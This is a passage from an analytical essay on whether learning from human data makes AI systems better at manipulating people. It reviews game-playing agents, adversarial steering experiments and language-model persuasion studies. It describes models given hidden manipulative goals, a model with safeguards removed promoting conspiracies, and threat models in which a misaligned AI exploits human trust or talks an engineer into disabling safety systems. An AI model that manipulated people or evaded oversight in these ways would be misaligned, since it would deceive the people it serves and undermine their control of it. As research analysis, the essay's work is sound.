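Records of human play also have gaps. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how people and the networks that imitate them divided up the cooking and serving in a game. The imitations covered only part of the range of human play, so a good score with an imitation doesn't guarantee a good score with people.

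Later researchers have tried to combine the benefits of human data and simulated players. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a model that can produce many different artificial partners, and that researchers can fit to simulated players, a small amount of human data, or both. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) added adversarial training and had 40 people each play six rounds, with a different agent every time, in two of the hardest kitchens. Because these studies compare training methods, they are more useful for deciding how to use a small amount of human data than for deciding whether an agent needs any.

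### Diplomacy: the same network, with and without people

The board game Diplomacy is a better test for the argument about danger, because players need allies to win and only one player can win outright. Seven players compete on a map of Europe to control 18 of its 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect at the same time. An army usually needs support from a neighbouring unit to dislodge a defender, and that unit may belong to another player.

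In the version called no-press Diplomacy, players can't talk. They have to show what they want through their moves. If the game ends in a draw, each player's score is

*C*ᵢ² / Σ *C*ⱼ²,

where *C* is the number of centres a player holds. If four players survive with 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres, the leader's score is 144/324, or 44%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%.

Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, first tried the AlphaGo Zero approach of training entirely by self-play. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting agent, DORA. Top human players faced it in a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, and could practise against it as often as they liked before the games that counted. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged a score of 73% as France, the harder side. The theory of two-player zero-sum games predicts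 this result.

But the theory's guarantee applies to an exact equilibrium, and DORA had only an approximation. A program that the researchers trained specifically to beat DORA won about 90% of the time, so a system can be better than every human at a game and still have weaknesses that a determined opponent can find.

In seven-player games, by contrast, one DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built from human games, scored 11.0%, below an equal share of 14.3%. One SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored 1.1%. DORA scored only 3% to 8% even against DORA agents from a second training run that differed only in its random starting point.

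DORA's trouble was with conventions. Suppose two players both want to attack a third. If one orders an army into Munich while the other supports an attack on the Ruhr, both waste their turns, though either attack might have worked if both had chosen it. A group does well if it always attacks Munich first, or always the Ruhr. Self-play finds one such set of habits, and there is no reason to expect it to match the human one. More intelligence wouldn't help much, because human conventions, like the British driving on the left, are easy to observe but can't be deduced from first principles.

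### Staying close to human play

Human games contain this information, but an agent that merely imitates them also copies people's mistakes. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, combined the two aims. They first trained a network to imitate human players. They then had the agent maximise its expected score minus a penalty for straying from that imitation:

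*u*(*π*) − *λ* · *D*(*π* ‖ *τ*).

Here *π* is the agent's policy, meaning the probability it gives to each move, and *τ* is the policy that imitates people. The divergence *D*, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

*D*(*π* ‖ *τ*) = Σ *π*(move) × log[*π*(move) / *τ*(move)].

It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the agent favours moves that people rarely make. The weight *λ* sets how much this term counts.

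Suppose people choose a move worth 0.5 90% of the time and a move worth 0.6 the other 10%. If the other players' moves are fixed, the best policy gives each move a probability proportional to *τ* × e^(value/*λ*), where *τ* is the probability that people choose that move. With *λ* = 1, the agent picks the better move 11% of the time, close to the human rate of 10%. With *λ* = 0.1, it does so 23% of the time, and with *λ* = 0.01, almost always.

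To predict the other players' moves, the resulting agent, Diplodocus, treated them as a mixture of types, some close to ordinary human play and some closer to the best play. When it chose its own moves, it gave very little weight to staying close to human play.

The agents in the table below all used the same network design, so the experiments come close to the fair test required for the third step of the argument. The first column of scores comes from games against a mixed pool of other agents. The second comes from a 200-game tournament in which each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was an agent but not which one. Sixty-two people took part, and each agent played 50 games.

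| Agent | How it used human games | Against other agents | Against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Not at all | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | As a starting point only | 15% | not entered |
| DNVI-NPU | As a starting point, and to suggest moves throughout its practice games | 20% | not entered |
| BRBot | To imitate the opponents it learned to beat | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-High | As an anchor throughout training | 28% | 27% |
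| Diplodocus-Low | As a weaker anchor throughout training | 29% | 26% |

Diplodocus-High ranked first and DORA 32nd among the 43 participants with at least five games. The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its own standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. The gap between Diplodocus and BRBot could easily be luck, and Bakhtin and colleagues say their results don't conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

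Starting from human games made surprisingly little difference by itself. DNVI, which started this way, scored only slightly better than DORA in the pool, because further self-play gradually moved it away from human habits. Agents that were kept close to those habits did much better.

Three expert players also judged the agents' moves without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest player, and all three chose a version of it as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. Being a good partner is more closely tied to playing well in Diplomacy than in most games, because a player who makes a good ally early on is well placed to eliminate that ally later.

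### Cicero and the problem with adding words

Ordinary Diplomacy consists mostly of talking. Players promise support, spread rumours and excuse past betrayals. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) presents Meta's Cicero, the first AI agent to play this version at a human level. Cicero combined a language model with a planning system. It inferred the other players' beliefs and intentions from the conversations, then chose a plan and wrote messages to further it. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

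Cicero is an impressive example of a system that uses a model of human behaviour to get what it wants from people. It is less useful as a test of whether human data gives an advantage, because it has no counterpart that learned without such data. Bakhtin and colleagues had already pointed out that self-play agents free to send any message would almost certainly not end up using English. Such an agent would lose to people because they could not understand it. Comparing it with Cicero would show that speaking the language helps, but not how much Cicero gained from knowing how people respond to flattery or threats.

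### Training an adversary on human choices

For the Overcooked and Diplomacy agents, dealing well with people was a means of scoring points. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained systems whose only task was to steer people.

The researchers first trained a neural network on records of people doing a simple task, until it could predict each choice from the person's earlier choices and rewards. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer this model of a person towards a target. The adversary could practise on the model hundreds of thousands of times, which would have been impossible with volunteers. Finally, they tested the adversary on real people who had not contributed to the records.

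In the first task, people chose between two squares, and after each choice a smiling or sad face showed them whether they had won a reward. Before each choice, the adversary secretly decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't make one better by giving it more rewards. The researchers trained the artificial person on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. Those people chose the target square 70% of the time.

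In simulated games, the adversary began by rewarding the target square until the player had settled on it. It then assigned rewards to the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that square, which used up those rewards without the player seeing them. If the player strayed to the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Some players tended to go back to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square, and the adversary placed rewards on the other square just after they had left it.

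The second task measured self-control. People saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common kind but not for the rare kind, which made up a tenth of the total. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about how each person was doing. After training on data from 770 people, it caused 139 new people to make an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. It spread the rare shapes over the whole task but put more of them near the end, when attention tends to slip.

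The third task was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could send some to a partner, whose role the adversary played. The experimenter tripled whatever the person sent, and the partner could return any share of it. If the person sent 10 units and the partner returned a third of the 30, each would end the round with 20. The researchers trained the artificial person on data from 232 people whose partner had returned random amounts, and then trained two adversaries, one to earn as much as possible and one to make the earnings equal.

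The selfish adversary, tested on 209 people, repaid people generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. proto.life's *Artificial Intelligence Is Learning to Manipulate You* gives the approximate earnings. The selfish adversary made 270 units and left people with 145. The random partner made 190 and left them with 260. The fair adversary, tested on 155 people, made 230 and left them with 240.

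These are real effects on people, but most of the comparisons are with chance or with a random partner, which is a weak baseline. A simple hand-written selfish rule, such as repaying half for five rounds and then nothing, might also have beaten a random partner.

One result from Dezfouli and colleagues bears directly on the value of human data. They also trained an adversary on a standard learning algorithm, which raises its estimate of an option after a reward and lowers it when there is none. This adversary got the algorithm to choose the target square 73% of the time. Against the artificial person it reached only 58%, while the adversary trained on the artificial person reached 76%. Knowledge of how learners behave in general therefore moved choices 8 percentage points above an even split, compared with 26 points for knowledge of how people behave.

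This experiment gives the clearest support for the third step of any described here, because both adversaries had the same task, limits and training method, and only one drew on human data. However, both were tested on the artificial person, which the second adversary had practised on, and this somewhat inflates its result. Against real people, its result fell from 76% to 70%. The paper gives no result for the first adversary against real people.

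A later analysis, *Attractor Inversion*, examines how such adversaries work. It fits networks with only four internal units to people's choices in the two-square and space-bar tasks, then looks at where a simulated person's preference settles if the same outcome keeps repeating. In the two-square task, the adversary significantly changed where preferences settled after unrewarded choices, but not after rewarded ones. The paper also proposes a way to audit a system for such covert steering. The audit would be useful if it works outside the laboratory, since people who see only their own rewards have little chance of noticing a pattern.

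Steering people doesn't always require a sophisticated model of them. proto.life also describes a game called Adversarial Taboo, in which an attacker tries to get the other side to say a secret word in conversation. The attacking program drew on a collection of Reddit discussions, and at each turn repeated a comment to which some user had once replied with that word. People playing against it lost 46% of games, won 10% and drew the rest. The program did little more than look up comments, but because the discussions included people's replies, even a simple search could find comments that worked.

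### From games to language models

Learning from people usually helped programs that had to coordinate with people or influence their choices, but programs that had to beat one opponent in a game of pure conflict did better without human data. The main exception is Strouse and colleagues' cooking agents. Bakhtin and colleagues note that methods without human data had worked in simplified settings but had not matched people in large games of cooperation.

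A contest between humans and a hostile AI system would look more like Go if the system could get everything it wanted by force, and more like Diplomacy if it needed people's help. Because humanity isn't a single player, a system that can offer some people a better deal than other people can may never have to fight everyone at once.

Unlike DORA, language models start with knowledge of what people expect from, for example, an apology, an invoice or a job interview. Without it, a system would probably give itself away within a sentence or two. The games support the claim that human data makes a system better at working with and through people, but they can't be used to estimate how large this advantage is in a language model, because a 14-point gap at Diplomacy doesn't predict how many more votes a model could sway or passwords it could steal.

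The participants also had little reason to resist. In the two-square task, both squares offered the same number of rewards, so participants lost little by being led to one of them. Unlike a person about to transfer their savings, the participants could not ask a friend for advice, take a day to decide or refuse to deal with the partner.

The games also kept general ability roughly constant, which is hard to do with language models. If a language model is persuasive, the Diplomacy results can't show whether that comes from its grasp of conventions, its knowledge of psychology or its general ability.

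DNVI's drift may matter for language models too. Developers have often used the same kind of penalty in post-training, with a reward model's score in place of the game score and an earlier version of the language model in place of the imitation of human players. The penalty keeps the model's writing close to what it learned from people while it gets better at earning reward. Training on tasks with checkable answers and a weak penalty, or none, might pull a model away from human ways of doing things, as self-play did with DNVI, and that could make it worse at dealing with people. But if training rewarded a model for getting people to agree, buy or keep talking, success would still depend on how people behave.

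In the trust game, how much people earned depended heavily on what the machine was rewarded for. The two adversaries learned from the same artificial person, built from 232 people's choices. The one trained to equalise earnings left its human partners with about 95 more units than the one trained to maximise its own.

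## How persuasive are current AI systems, and is human data the reason?

The fourth step of the argument is that the gain in power over people is large enough to matter. Recent experiments with tens of thousands of people have measured how persuasive language models are overall, but the argument depends on how much of that persuasiveness comes from having learned about people.

Kobi Hackenburg led three of the main studies. He is a researcher at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

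### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK, all of whom had given informed consent. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree), chatted with a model for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue for. Across 707 issues, they measured the persuasive effect as

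effect = average rating after persuasion − average rating in the control group,

where the control group had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points. So if the control group ended at 50, people who had talked to a persuasive model ended at about 59.

The researchers then looked at what raised or lowered that figure.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
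| Picking replies with a reward model for persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same, with companies' finished models | 0.6 |
| Further training on about 9,000 successful conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

Post-training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness because OpenAI had post-trained them differently. That difference is more than twice the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power.

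The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one. This raised a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older of the two GPT-4o versions. Training a model to imitate successful conversations did not reliably help.

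Personalisation did little to increase persuasion, adding no more than one point in any version. The simplest version gave the model the participant's first rating and their reasons for it. Other versions added nine facts about the participant, such as age and political party, and used them in training.

The researchers also compared eight instructions for the model. The most effective, to provide facts and evidence, beat a plain "Be as persuasive as you can" by 2.3 points. Two techniques with a good reputation among psychologists and campaigners did worse than the plain instruction. One was moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. The other was deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

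The most effective instructions also led models to make more fact-checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. However, the researchers did not vary the number of claims by itself, and an instruction to use evidence may change a conversation in other ways.

More claims also meant more false ones. The models' claims were 81% accurate overall, but the newer GPT-4o's were 62% accurate when it was told to use facts and 78% accurate when it was given other instructions. Telling a large Llama model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims seem more like a by-product of making many claims than a cause of persuasion.

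Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims it produced were inaccurate. A follow-up on GPT-4o found that between 36% and 42% of its effect remained after a month.

### Against debaters and canvassers

A nine-point effect is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. (The newsletter Import AI (2026) covered the study in June under its earlier title, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*.) The 6,923 people whom the models and humans tried to persuade had agreed to take part, but the researchers did not tell them whether they were chatting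 with a person or a machine.

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Effect in points | AI's lead over them |
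|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then brought back 43 of the debaters for eight hours of coaching. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, though the improvement could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

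The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held its replies to a similar length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was as persuasive as the debaters to within about 1.7 points either way.

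Listeners were bad at telling which claims to believe. Their sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

These results apply to typed conversations between strangers. Canvassers might do better in person, and a friend or family doctor starts with more trust than a stranger does. The effects had also mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

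### From opinions to actions

People give up nothing when they move a slider on a survey, so Hackenburg and colleagues ran another experiment in which participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and one with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and detected no remaining effect from either conversation.

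In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to an AI model made people more likely to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation with an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The researchers paid the 14,779 participants and debriefed them afterwards. They recorded signatures straight after the chat and did not measure lasting commitment.

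The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Arguing with information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the techniques raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. Other strategies that worked well for getting signatures included having people plan when and how they would act, and asking for a small commitment before a larger one.

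Part of the explanation is that opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already had. A supporter who hasn't yet signed does not need a long list of facts about nuclear weapons. The finding that information matters most therefore applies to changing opinions, and we can't assume that it also applies to getting people to act. This makes it hard to estimate the danger from opinion studies alone, because an AI system that manipulated people would usually do so to get them to act.

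### Covert aims and false beliefs

Most of these experiments measured persuasion, whether fair or unfair. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tried to measure manipulation specifically. They work at Google DeepMind and tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The conversations were about public policy, investments or food supplements.

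One version of the model had a hidden goal, such as steering people towards the riskier of two investment funds, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. These included appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. A second version had the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive anyone. Instead of using an AI, a third group of participants read cards that favoured one side.

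The model was most effective on investments. Both versions changed people's choice of funds more often than the cards did, and led more people to stake part of a bonus on that choice. On public policy, both changed opinions and made people more willing to sign a petition, but did not reliably increase donations. Its weakest results were on supplements, where the version without manipulative instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

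In the policy conversations, the version with manipulative instructions used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version, but it was no more successful on most measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's views, while maligning other groups and sowing doubt about the world were correlated with more. These correlations come from an exploratory analysis and may not show what caused the change. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt when a conversation was already going badly.

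The participants had signed up for a study, but the researchers concealed its purpose. For example, they told some participants they were testing an investment platform, and told others that a donation would go to a charity, which did not in fact exist. The researchers explained the deception afterwards with a video and a quiz. They took all the measurements in a single session, before this explanation, so the results show only immediate effects.

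*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model is as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for or against it. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version had similar effects in both directions, and its safeguards rarely stopped it from arguing for a conspiracy theory.

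When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favour of the conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to about 4.6, while its effect against them stayed near 11. Dishonesty therefore helped the model promote the theories, although it had not helped the Llama model argue about British politics. A likely reason is that most political questions have true and relevant facts on both sides, while very few such facts support conspiracy theories.

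The researchers told people afterwards that the model had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its claims. Belief then fell below where it had started, which is encouraging evidence about corrections. Correcting the participants was the right thing to do, but it meant the experiment couldn't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted if no one had arranged a correction, as is the case outside a study.

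### Insight into people, or a good memory?

If AI persuades mostly by supplying many claims, and tailoring them to the listener adds little, then its persuasiveness seems to depend more on speed and broad knowledge than on skill at judging people. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* draws on the 2025 levers study and another on voters, and similarly attributes chatbots' persuasive power less to psychological manipulation than to an accumulation of factual claims.

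*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) gives this view more support with an experiment called MindGames. A persuader and a target with different priorities choose between three proposals, and the target lacks some of the facts. The persuader has to reveal the facts that make its preferred proposal attractive while holding back those that would help the others. In one condition, the persuader already knows what the target knows and wants, while in the other it has to find out by asking.

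Suppose a persuader wants a town to build a swimming pool, and the target cares about cost and noise. If the pool would be cheap but loud, a good persuader mentions the price and doesn't mention the noise. Doing this on purpose requires a model of what the target knows and cares about.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) found that OpenAI's o3 failed at reasoning about a target's mental state in controlled conditions, yet was highly effective at persuading real people. When the target's knowledge and priorities were hidden, o3 asked about them less often than human persuaders did and disclosed more information. So a system can persuade people without working out what they know or care about.

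This counts against one version of the worry about human data, in which the AI manipulates a person by understanding them very well. Human data could still be important, because the AI's facts and its ability to put them into clear, friendly English also come from human records.

The experiment with debaters helps separate these contributions. The AI's four-point lead depended on speed and length. Typing speed comes from computer hardware, so this lead did not come directly from human data, although the model could write long replies only because it had enough material to fill them. The slower AI was still as good as coached champions, with an effect of about 10 points. That remaining skill must come largely from what the model learned in training, which was mostly on human text.

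The personalisation results show only that a few facts about a particular person add little. A model may still have learned a lot about what people generally find convincing, and it would use this with everyone, whether or not it was given their age. Similarly, a double-glazing salesperson can use the same script at every house, and that script can still draw on its writer's knowledge of homeowners. Models also predict groups much better than individuals, which may be one reason tailoring adds so little.

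There is also some evidence that tailoring arguments to the person can help. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a study of 900 people in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. Both the persuader and the information differ in that comparison, so it can't show how much the information alone helped.

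The reward model in the levers study is the closest thing to a direct test of whether human data makes AI more persuasive. It was trained on records of what an AI had said to people in conversation and how far their opinions then moved. It raised the open models' persuasive effect by 2.3 points. With it, the models also made 1.15 more claims per conversation, but at 0.3 points per claim, that would account for only about 0.35 points of the gain. The rest may come from choosing better things to say, which would be a kind of insight into people. This calculation is rough because the 0.3 figure comes from comparing instructions and may not apply to a reward model.

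One objection to the argument is that reading teaches a system to predict people but gives it no practice in changing their minds. The reward model shows how a developer could supply that practice using online surveys. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, instead turned existing records of people persuading each other into training environments. Small models trained in them became significantly more persuasive by the measures used in those environments. The AI Security Institute does not allow Hackenburg's team to share most of the transcripts from the expert study, partly because someone could use them to train persuasive models.

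To separate the effect of insight into people from the effects of fluency and knowledge, researchers would need to train two models that match in factual knowledge and writing ability. They would train one on ordinary human text. For the other, they would remove as much as possible about how people influence each other, including novels, sales manuals, family arguments on forums and psychology textbooks. Both models would then argue the same positions to people, in replies of the same length and with the same number of claims. If the first model were more persuasive, the difference would measure how much its insight into people contributed, while equal results would mean that fluency and knowledge are enough.

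No one appears to have published such an experiment. Training two large models for it would be expensive, and removing accounts of people influencing each other from human writing would be difficult, since even an encyclopedia describes elections and frauds. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* instead compares stages of training that come after a model has learned from human text.

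A cheaper experiment would answer part of the question. Researchers could list forty facts about a policy and have a model argue from ten of them. For half of the participants, the model would choose the ten it rated most convincing, and for the other half, a program would pick ten at random. The same model would write every message, so any difference in persuasion would come from the model's skill at choosing facts that persuade people.

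The fourth step is only partly tested until someone runs experiments like these. Current AI systems persuade people well enough to matter, at least briefly, and human data as a whole is probably a large part of the reason. But nobody has measured how much of a language model's persuasiveness comes from its model of people.

### Does persuasion have a ceiling?

Some sceptics accept these results but doubt that AI can become much more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds only 1.6 points, which supports their doubt, since raising the effect from 10 points to 20 would take roughly two million times as much computing power. Better post-training could be quicker, but Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories of communication in which there are hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded.

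According to an article from Bocconi University, there is a ceiling on how persuasive a single message can be, and small models already match human writers. The article adds that tailoring, conversation and repetition might shift this limit. In the levers study, chatting with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, so the ceiling is specific to single messages.

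Strong opinions also make people harder to persuade. In the summer of 2024, more than 2,300 Americans talked to chatbots that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump, and Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, notes that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). These shifts are well below the nine-point average for policy issues in the UK, as we would expect if people are harder to move on questions they have already settled.

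The main practical limit on AI persuasion may be getting people's attention. Hackenburg's teams paid people to talk about politics for about ten minutes, which most people don't do for fun. If each conversation with a campaign's bot shifted opinion by 10 points, but only one voter in a hundred chatted with it, average opinion among all voters would move by about a tenth of a point. But people already talk to general-purpose chatbots for other reasons, so a persuader that controlled one would have much less trouble getting their attention.

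*Levels of superpersuasion*, a forum post about how far such abilities could go, suggests one reason for a ceiling: much everyday persuasion depends on having something to offer. A mediocre car salesman can give you a ride in a nice car, and an employer can pay you, but an AI with only words may not get very far. The post also points out that charismatic leaders have led people to devote their lives to causes they would never otherwise have chosen. If humans can do this, AI should be able to as well.

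The example of leaders shows that persuasion can have larger effects than a shift of 10 or 15 points on a survey, at least for some listeners. But we remember the few who succeeded and not the thousands who were ignored, and successful leaders also had organisations, crowds and often a crisis to help them. They are therefore weak evidence that any human or machine could reliably talk a particular person into something that person has good reason to refuse. The experiments don't test this, because their highest stakes for participants were small sums of money and a signature, far lower than the stakes for an engineer asked to disable a safety system.

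*Levels of superpersuasion* treats persuasion mostly as something one party does to another in conversation. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a salesman is the wrong comparison, because it will usually be in people's interest to trust what a very capable AI tells them, and the question will be whether they notice when something is off. For example, an accountant whose AI assistant has been right about her last 500 tax returns has no particular reason to check the next one, so the assistant doesn't need charisma for her to accept an error.

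This seems the best reply to the ceiling, because it does not require AI to be better at rhetoric than today's models are. It also changes how human data matters. The accountant trusts the assistant because of its record of being right, which depends more on its knowledge of tax than on its knowledge of her. A model of her habits would be useful only if the system were trying to deceive her, because it could then predict which returns she would double-check. The persuasion experiments put strangers together for a few minutes, so they can't measure how strong this kind of trust would be after a year of good advice.

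## Does the same human data also make AI safer?

The fifth step of the argument is that the safety benefits of human data don't make up for the added skill at manipulation. This step could be wrong even if the other four are correct, because a system can be very good at persuading people and still never mislead anyone. As the earlier example with invented numbers showed, human data could be worth having if it improved a system's aims enough.

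### Why optimists want AI to learn from people

Quintin Pope, who attributed humans' rapid rise to culture, and fellow AI researcher Nora Belrose made the optimistic case in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". They put the chance that AI causes human extinction at about 1% and called it "a tail risk worth considering", according to Steven Byrnes's critical reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

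Much of Pope and Belrose's confidence comes from the moral judgements in nearly all human writing. They argue that a model can't predict this writing well without learning those judgements, and that the values most people share are simple enough to learn early. They conclude that AI will absorb an ordinary ethical code before it becomes capable enough to be dangerous, and that it would go on protecting people even if it stopped obeying them.

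Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to clear her late father's house before Friday. If the agent has learned from letters, novels and accounts of family quarrels over wills, it can work out that it should keep the wedding photographs, and that it shouldn't let the neighbours take whatever they want just to save time. An agent that had learned only about rooms and objects would need a list of everything it mustn't throw away.

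The tests of partly trained models give some support to the claim about timing. Models learned to track other people's beliefs only late in training, if at all. Because text that condemns lying is common, a model might learn that people disapprove of lies well before it can lie cleverly.

Pope and Belrose also argue that developers have more control over an AI system than any parent has over a child, because developers choose all its data, decide what to reward, test it in millions of situations and can adjust every number inside it. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a short reply to the essay, accepts that access to these numbers is a reason for hope, but points out that having access to them is very different from understanding them.

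Human data also makes AI easier to understand. Models that reason at length before answering do much of that reasoning in ordinary language, which is what they learned from, so a supervisor can read it. An engineer who finds "she never checks the second invoice" in a model's notes has a warning that would be hard to get from a list of numbers. A system that developed its own way of thinking might leave no readable notes. Garrabrant had this in mind when he weighed the danger of alien reasoning against the danger of human models.

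Another hope is that a system that learns from people will behave roughly as people do. According to a reader's summary of *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope expects AI systems to fall within a small, human-like part of the space of possible minds, partly because they learn from human text. *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* predicts that human-level language models will, by default, behave about as well or as badly as humans. Societies already limit human selfishness through laws, police and economic incentives, and humanity has survived the crime and war that still occur.

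Those methods may work less well on AI. Prison deters a dishonest clerk, but it is unclear what would deter a program. Scale is also a problem. A model that held 100 million conversations a day and cheated in one of every thousand, a respectable rate for a human, would cheat people 100,000 times a day.

### Would a good imitator take over?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2025) apply the idea of a human range to catastrophic risk. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating humans very badly, so the better a system imitates people, the less we should expect this from it. Cohen and Hutter limit the claim to systems that only imitate, and think some other kinds of AI are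 dangerous.

An earlier mathematical result supports them. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2022) describe an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and can ask a human demonstrator what to do, though it needs to ask less and less often. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, its probability with the imitator in charge also has an upper limit. For example, if a bookkeeper would almost never empty the company's bank account, the theorem limits the chance that her imitator will.

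The historical part of the argument is weaker, because no human has ever been able to take control of humanity. Plenty of people have seized as much power as they could, including the conquerors of Mexico and Peru, and we don't know what they would have done with the ability to outthink everyone and copy themselves. The point about extinction is stronger, because it concerns what people want, and nearly everybody wants to keep someone alive. But a system that imitated an ambitious human might be content to rule us, which would still mean that humans had lost control.

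Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an imitator could become dangerous. One, which they trace to Yudkowsky, is that predicting people very well requires deciding what to think about. A system might therefore contain a part whose goal is accurate prediction, and that part might realise that it could predict better if it controlled the world's computers.

They reply that such a part has only ever affected a calculation inside one machine. The part needs to know a great deal about the Earth to predict people, but it doesn't need to know how its own choices affect the Earth. A learner that prefers simple explanations won't add that knowledge, so taking over will not appear among its options. This is a good reply for a system that only predicts, but not for an AI agent that sends emails and reads the answers, because the agent sees that its choices affect the world.

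Today's leading models do more than imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes them as systems trained to earn reward, with a penalty for straying from a base model that only predicts. A penalty of this kind kept the Diplomacy agent Diplodocus close to human play, but Cohen and colleagues show that it can be an unreliable safeguard.

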